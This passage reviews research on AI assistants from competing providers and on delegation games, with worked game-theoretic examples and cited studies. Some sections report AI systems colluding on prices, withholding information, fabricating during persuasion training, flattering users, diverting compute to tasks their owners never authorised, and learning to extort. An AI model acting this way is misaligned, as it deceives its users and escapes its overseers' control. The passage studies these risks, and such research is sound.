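| Reports her beliefs honestly in each round, then chooses with Boltzmann noise | Her information and the assistants' are substitutes | Utility with full information, minus 2ε, a noise term and an estimation error |
| Tests all assistants and uses only the best one | None | u* − 2ε |

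Information is a substitute if it is less useful to someone who already has the other side's information, as with two noisy readings of the same temperature. For the noisy user, the noise term is log(n)/β, where n is the number of actions. With three actions and β = 20, it is 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimation error is a bigger problem because it shrinks so slowly as the conversation gets longer. With three actions, the guarantee stays below zero for more than 10¹⁵ rounds. The theorem shows that the incentive to be helpful remains when the user is noisy, but its guarantee isn't useful for a conversation of ordinary length.

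If providers can reveal everything, there is always an equilibrium in which they do, because when two assistants tell the user everything, neither provider can change what she learns by changing its own rule. The theorems show that the other equilibria are almost as good for her.

Economists had proved similar results under different conditions. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) showed that senders with exactly opposed interests reveal the state in every equilibrium, but its condition fails if there are more states than actions. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) showed that two senders are enough for full information, but each must have some chance of sharing the receiver's goal. Collina and colleagues need neither condition. In their drug example, only the companies' biases are opposed, and everyone knows that no company is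 fully aligned.

### When providers ignore their rivals

Several advisers whose biases cancel aren't enough if each acts as though it were the only one. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A correct verdict is worth 2 to the judge and a wrong one 1. The prosecutor gets the judge's payoff if the judge convicts and nothing otherwise, while the defence lawyer gets the same payoff only if the judge acquits. The two lawyers' payoffs always add up to the judge's, so their biases cancel exactly.

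If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer describes every innocent defendant as innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. A defendant described as innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and this judge acquits when the odds are even. After hearing both lawyers, the judge gets an average payoff of 5/3, the same as from convicting everybody, while full information would give 2.

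A prosecutor who anticipates the defence's strategy reveals the truth instead, because doing so doubles the prosecutor's payoff from 2/3 to 4/3. The judge then gets every verdict right.

### Personas, films and opinion polls

The researchers tested whether the condition is plausible by checking how well weighted combinations of models match a person's preferences. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini rated the morality of 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset under a prompt describing an ordinary person, and these ratings were the user's utility. The researchers had a model rephrase the prompt to create 100 personas, which were the providers. In another test, the user's utility was people's average rating of each film in the MovieLens dataset, and the providers were again 100 personas.

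With weights that sum to 1, the best combination of personas had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single persona on ETHICS and 71 per cent lower on MovieLens. The root-mean-square error was roughly 31 and 46 per cent lower, respectively. A plain average did worse than the best single persona on MovieLens, so the weights matter. The third test used OpinionQA, a set of American opinion polls, with individual respondents as users and nine language models as providers. The best non-negative combination again matched people better than the best single model.

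These results are encouraging but don't establish the condition. The theorems require the error to be small for every action and state, while a low mean squared error allows large errors for some of them. The ETHICS test was also easy, because the personas were rewordings of the prompt that defined the user.

Collina and colleagues then simulated the game in which the user picks one assistant, with up to six providers. In one of their utility tables, each of three states has a best action worth 0.92 to the user and a compromise worth 0.78. If the states are equally likely and the user follows the recommendations, provider 1's favourite policy gives her 0.83 on average. Provider 2 gains if it draws the user away with a policy worth 0.87 to her, and provider 3 gains if it then draws her away from provider 2 with the ideal policy, worth 0.92.

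In the simulations, the user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound, though it sometimes equalled it. Having two providers instead of one usually made a big difference. However, the games were tiny, and equilibria are hard to find in larger ones. Yachbes and Tardos cite a 2024 proof by Hossain and colleagues that computing even one sender's best response is NP-hard when there are several senders.

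### Collusion

Like the teammates in an adversarial team game, providers might gain by changing their rules together. In the drug example, the three companies can't all gain by agreeing to mislead the doctor, because their total payoff falls whenever hers does. They could all gain if one company had much more at stake than the others and could pay them.

Suppose company A gets 12 extra points for each prescription of its drug, while the others still get 3. The condition still holds exactly, with weights of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. If all the assistants reveal nothing, company A gains 6 points per patient compared with honest advice, and each rival loses 2.1. Company A can pay each rival 2.5 points to keep its assistant uninformative and still gain 1 point per patient. The doctor's payoff then returns to 4.8.

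Competition is no worse than collusion in many models of persuasion. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) describes work by Gentzkow and Kamenica showing that competing senders reveal more than colluding ones if each sender can, on its own, bring about any outcome in which the receiver knows more. But the user can't count on this result if the assistants can collude.

AI systems may also collude without an explicit agreement. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), language models that ran competing firms in a simulated market cut production and raised prices together. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that such coordination often breaks down, for example when there are more firms or when some are less patient. Differences in capability could make it more stable, though. Both papers study markets for goods, and assistants that withhold information might be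 harder to catch than firms that raise prices, because the user can't see what they withhold.

One controller might also run many firms' systems. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models AI agents that divert computing capacity from useful work to tasks their owners never authorised. Market prices limit this diversion because useful capacity becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. Putting more firms under one controller can increase or reduce diversion, since the controller takes into account both the lower wages that diversion causes and the greater risk to its own firms. In Pinter's model, diversion also raises the risk of a loss to the whole economy. Collina and colleagues leave such harms out, so their guarantee protects the user but not the people her decision affects, unless she cares about them.

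### A bias that every provider shares

Competition can't remove a bias that all the providers share. Suppose 70 per cent of patients need a certain drug and 30 per cent need none. The right decision is again worth 6 points to the doctor and the wrong one 4, but now every company gets 3 extra points from any prescription, whoever makes the drug. If no assistant reveals anything, the doctor prescribes to everybody and averages 5.4, and each company averages 8.4. Honest advice would give her 6 but lower each company's payoff to 8.1, so no company has a reason to offer it. Adding a hundred more companies with the same bias wouldn't help. The smallest possible ε is 1.5, so the theorem guarantees her only 3 points, less than the 5.4 she gets without advice.

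Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition might arise because developers try to match the user's utility but make random errors. If those errors are independent and average to zero, a large enough set of models will meet the condition. For a problem with three actions and three states, the paper's formula requires 295 models for an ε of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. There are far fewer major developers than that, and their errors are probably not independent.

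*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, since some questions are hard for all of them. Factual errors are also distinct from differences in goals. If all the assistants have the same mistaken information, a perfectly aligned assistant with that information would make the same mistake, so u* itself is lower.

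If each assistant favours its own developer, their biases could cancel out. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred the company linked to whichever identity they had been given. *Value Leakage* (2026) found a less regular pattern in a test about the prospects of language models. GPT-5.5 didn't favour OpenAI, and Gemini showed a bias against Google.

### Promises and how to check them

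The argument also assumes that each company can commit to how its assistant will behave. Suppose the doctor signs with company A because its assistant was honest when she tested it. When a patient needs drug B, company A gets 6 points from honest advice and 7 from selling its own drug, so it would gain by quietly updating the assistant to recommend its own drug. A doctor who expects this has no reason to trust the test. Collina and colleagues consider commitment realistic for models with fixed weights, but note that it may fit less well as assistants change over time. Models of "cheap talk", in which nobody can commit, might then be more appropriate.

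Even if providers keep their promises, the user has to judge the assistants correctly. In the theorems she knows every conversation rule and what each is worth to her, so providers can withhold information but can't fool her about how reliable they are. Real models, however, can make things up. When Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models only to change another model's beliefs, fabrications per game rose more than fourfold (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*). Users may also like the wrong qualities. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) cites findings by Cheng and colleagues that flattering models harm people's judgement but that people trust and prefer them. If users choose assistants by that preference, competition rewards flattery.

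A doctor can check some of an assistant's advice against what happens to her patients. This is much harder when decisions are rare or their results take years to appear, and in those cases a provider could mislead her with the least risk of losing her as a customer.

### One market, many users

Four of the five researchers extended the model to several users in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026). They found that the outcome depends on whether providers can offer each user a different assistant.

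In a simplified version of their example, each of two providers gets 1/3 if its own user makes the right choice and 2/3 if the other user makes no choice for lack of information. If both users must get the same assistant, both providers prefer to reveal nothing and earn 2/3 each, because informing one user would also inform the other, and the provider would gain 1/3 but lose 2/3. With personalised assistants, each provider informs its own user, so both users choose correctly and the providers earn only 1/3 each. Both providers would earn more by agreeing to stay silent, but each would gain by breaking the agreement.

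More generally, personalisation gives every user nearly the benefit of an aligned assistant if each provider's utility splits into a separate part for each user and every user's utility is close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. If all users get the same assistant, the researchers need the stronger condition that each provider's utility is close to a weighted combination of the users' utilities. A single new user whose interests don't fit can then make the result fail for the others.

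The extension also lets providers have different information, which weakens the guarantee. The benchmark becomes an aligned assistant that knows only what every relevant provider knows. If just one company has run the decisive trial of a drug, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the doctor will hear about it.

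## Assistants acting for different people

The drug companies' assistants all advised the same doctor. Suppose instead that every human has their own assistant, and the assistants deal with one another, for example to schedule a meeting or share a road. Even if each assistant wants exactly what its human wants, the humans may want different things, which leaves a coordinator with no common reward to maximise.

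Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model this situation with equal numbers of humans and assistants. Only the assistants act. Each combination of their actions has payoffs in two games. Payoffs in the agent game are what the assistants try to maximise, and payoffs in the principal game are what the humans get. The researchers do not model how an assistant learns its human's goal. They take the assistant's goal as given, whether or not it matches the human's, and study how well the humans do.

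### Two cars and two routes

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each carry a passenger and can take the autobahn or the beachfront road. A car's payoff is 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront road. If both cars take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beachfront road. The passengers have their own preferences about speed and comfort. In each pair of payoffs, the first is for car 1 or its passenger.

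| Car 1's route | Car 2's route | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so in the only Nash equilibrium both cars take the autobahn, and the passengers' payoffs average 2.5. If car 1 took the beachfront and car 2 the autobahn, the average would be 5 and each passenger would get their highest possible payoff, so the passengers agree about the best outcome even though their cars don't.

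Cooperation between the cars wouldn't reliably solve this. Either way of splitting up between the roads raises the cars' own average from 3 to 4, so they have no joint reason to prefer one over the other. The passengers, however, average 5 one way and 3 the other.

Giving car 1 its passenger's payoffs would solve the problem. Car 2 always takes the autobahn, so car 1 would choose the beachfront, where its payoff would be 4 instead of 2. Giving only car 2 its passenger's payoffs would raise the passengers' average to 3 at most, because car 1 would stay on the autobahn.

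### Four things that can go wrong

Sourbut and colleagues measure four possible sources of trouble on a scale from 0 to 1.

Individual alignment is the similarity between an assistant's preferences and its human's. Many sets of payoffs express the same preferences, so the payoffs first need a common scale. If vᵢ and v̂ᵢ are the rescaled payoffs of assistant i and its human, then

IAᵢ = 1 − ½ ‖v̂ᵢ − vᵢ‖

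where ‖·‖ measures distance. For the cars, the paper subtracts the midpoint of each player's payoffs, divides by the largest deviation from it, and uses the largest remaining gap as the distance. In the order of the table, car 1's payoffs become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap is 4/3, so car 1's individual alignment is 1/3. Car 2's is 5/6. (The general theory uses a different kind of distance, such as the ordinary Euclidean one, so that only exactly opposite preferences score 0.)

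Individual capability is how well an assistant pursues its own goal, given what the others do. It is 0 if the assistant gets the reward of its worst reply, 1 if it gets the reward of its best, and proportional in between. If car 2 is on the autobahn, car 1 gets a reward of 2 on one road and 3 on the other. If car 1 picks the better road 90 per cent of the time, it averages 2.9, so its capability is 0.9.

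Collective alignment is the similarity of the assistants' preferences to one another:

CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ) ‖μ − vᵢ‖

Here mᵢ is the strength of assistant i's preferences, which is the number its payoffs were divided by, and μ is the average of the rescaled payoffs, weighted by strength. The cars score 1/3, and the passengers score 0.625 by the same calculation.

Collective capability is how much better the assistants do than in their worst equilibrium. Let w₀ be their average payoff in that equilibrium and w* the highest average they could reach together. Assistants that respond perfectly and have a collective capability of CC average at least w₀ + CC(w* − w₀). For the cars, w₀ is 3 and w* is 4, so a collective capability of 0.5 guarantees them an average of at least 3.5. Their passengers could still average anything from 2.75 to 5.

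### Perfect assistants, bad outcomes

Now let every assistant have perfect individual alignment and capability. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the humans can still lose almost everything, even in a game with only one equilibrium. The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma, in which each assistant can cooperate or defect. Payoffs that fit the proof are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
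| Cooperate | 0.99 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.01 |

Whatever the other assistant does, each assistant gets its human 0.01 more by defecting, so both defect, and their humans get 0.01 each instead of 0.99. Each assistant has done the best it could for its human. Replacing 0.01 with a small enough number makes the loss arbitrarily close to total.

Similar goals don't rule this out either. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers claim compensation for identical lost suitcases, and each can claim any whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 extra and the higher claimant 2 less. The travellers' payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they want nearly the same thing. But each gains by claiming 1 less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. Using a version of this game, the researchers show that collective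 alignment can approach 1 while the humans' loss approaches the whole range of payoffs.

If the assistants also have perfect collective capability, they reach an outcome where no human could do better without another doing worse, but the humans' total payoff may not be the highest possible. Suppose one option gives your neighbour 3 and you nothing, and another gives you 2 and your neighbour nothing. If your assistant doubles your payoffs, the assistants will together choose your option, because 4 is more than 3. Your assistant still has perfect individual alignment, since doubling the payoffs doesn't change your preferences.

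### How much the humans can lose

The main theorem limits the humans' loss compared with their best joint outcome. With hats for the humans' quantities and n pairs, it is

ŵ* − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term is the loss from assistants having the wrong preferences. K is a constant that depends on the distance measure. In the square brackets, w₀ − w_ε is the most the assistants can lose through their individual errors, and the rest is their loss from failing to cooperate. The factor r* converts the assistants' units into the humans'. R accounts for differences in this conversion rate between pairs, as with the assistant that counted double, and it disappears if the rates are equal or the assistants all have the same preferences.

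Collective alignment limits how good even the best outcome can be. If w₊ is the average if everybody could have their favourite outcome at once, then

w₊ − w* ≤ (K/n) Σᵢ mᵢ(1 − CA)

The theorem identifies the conditions for a good outcome, but its bound on the loss can be too loose to be useful. For two capable cars that don't cooperate, the bound on the passengers' average loss is 3.67. The actual loss is 2.5, and it couldn't exceed 3.5 whatever the cars did.

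The researchers also generated random games with about ten outcomes, 25 for each setting. They varied one measure at a time while holding the other three at 0.9. The humans' average payoff rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. They attribute this difference to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. Larger games showed the same overall pattern, but with looser bounds.

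In another test, they estimated the measures from a limited sample of outcomes in 100 random games of various sizes. Estimates of alignment were much more accurate than estimates of capability. To judge capability, an observer has to know what the assistants could have achieved, and assistants that always play well never show the alternatives. The observer also has to see them act both alone and together, and even then gets only an upper limit. The accuracy of the alignment estimates depends on the generous assumption that the observer sees everybody's payoffs for each sampled outcome. An observer who sees only behaviour faces all the ambiguities of multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning.

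### Assistants that learn from each other

Delegation games treat collective capability as a fixed property of the assistants. If the assistants learn while they interact, this capability can grow or collapse during training. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2, so each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

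Each learning agent is a small neural network that reads the whole history of the current game. It plays half its games against another learner and half against a simple program with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. Nobody tells the agent which kind of opponent it has. The researchers tried two training methods, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and predictive policy improvement (PPI). A2C is a standard trial-and-error method, like PPO. PPI trains a network to predict how the game will continue, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and shifts towards actions with better predicted results.

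With both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting if they trained only against other learners, or if the researchers told them who their opponent was. The payoffs were the same in all these cases.

Weis and colleagues explain the result by analyzing the parts of the training separately. An agent that meets many unknown opponents in training learns to work out during a game how its opponent behaves, and to respond accordingly. Adapting this way, without any change to the network's weights, is called in-context learning.

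An agent that adapts in this way can be extorted. Suppose its opponent cooperates with probability 0.8 after the agent has cooperated and never after it has defected. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now but raises it by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average in the next round, so the agent does best to cooperate until the last round. It then averages about 0.6 per round while the extortioner averages 1.2. When the researchers froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort. With A2C it earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. With PPI it earned about 0.9, still more than its victim.

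The researchers then let two extortioners play each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during the game, and training reinforced the change. With the rule above, for instance, each player would gain by cooperating more often than the rule specifies. The random opponents matter because they keep the learners adaptive. An agent that already knows its opponent has no need to adapt during the game, so the opponent cannot extort it.

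When the human and assistant shared a payoff, it helped if one of them changed slowly and the other quickly. Here each agent changes at both speeds, since its behaviour adapts quickly within a game while its weights change slowly over many games.

This route to cooperation isn't fully reliable. When the researchers started two A2C agents as extortioners, the agents first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell back into defection. The game's fixed length could also undermine cooperation. Two perfectly rational players who know that there are 100 rounds will defect in the last round because nothing follows it and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round. Weis and colleagues expect networks as small as theirs to treat 100 rounds much like an endless game, but more capable agents, which the experiment doesn't test, might not.

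### Does aligning each pair come first?

Researchers disagree about how many of the problems between assistants need solving in advance. Some think the urgent technical problem is getting one AI system to do what one human wants, and that people can then settle their differences through markets, contracts and politics, as they do now. Others think interactions between assistants will cause disasters that aligning each assistant with its own user can't prevent.

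Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that the case of one human and one system won't last. Once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, other people will want a share of the control, its creators will want to sell copies, and competitors will want to build their own. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, and agents with different goals may conflict. Agents may also collude where people want them to compete, so the cooperation that Weis and colleagues produced would be a failure if the agents were setting prices for rival shops.

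A common reply is that stories of disaster among supposedly aligned systems tend to include misaligned ones. An assistant that really served a company's owners would have no reason to keep expanding production until they ran out of clean water. It could warn them and help them negotiate with their rivals, who face the same danger. On this view, cooperation is one of the tasks people can delegate to aligned assistants.

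The other side answers that an assistant can follow instructions faithfully and still make things worse. Suppose every company's board would like to review its assistant's decisions, but reviews are slow, and a company that drops them gains an advantage over its rivals. Each board then tells its assistant to act without review. The assistant may warn against this and then comply. All the boards would prefer that everyone agree to keep the reviews, but each gains by dropping its own whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

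The theorem about perfect assistants settles part of this dispute by showing that aligning every pair doesn't guarantee good outcomes. But people faced prisoner's dilemmas long before AI, and the theorem doesn't show that the remedy has to be technical. Collective capability includes any means of reaching a better outcome, including laws and treaties. The example of the two cars supports the other side, since aligning car 1 alone would give both passengers their best outcome.

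The experiment by Weis and colleagues is better evidence for technical work on interaction, although it covers only one simple game. Whether the agents cooperated depended on whom they trained against and what they knew about their opponents, which are choices developers make. Collina and colleagues' work on competing providers complicates both positions, because there the interaction gave the user good advice even though no single assistant was aligned with her.

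Much depends on whether institutions can keep up with AI. As a reason for optimism, Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. Their reason for pessimism is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing trading programs made the American stock market plunge within minutes. They don't predict which pattern AI will follow, but argue that working out technical solutions before the world becomes unstable enough to need them is wise. The case for waiting is strongest where people have time to notice a bad equilibrium and negotiate a way out, and weakest where assistants act for them faster than they can follow.
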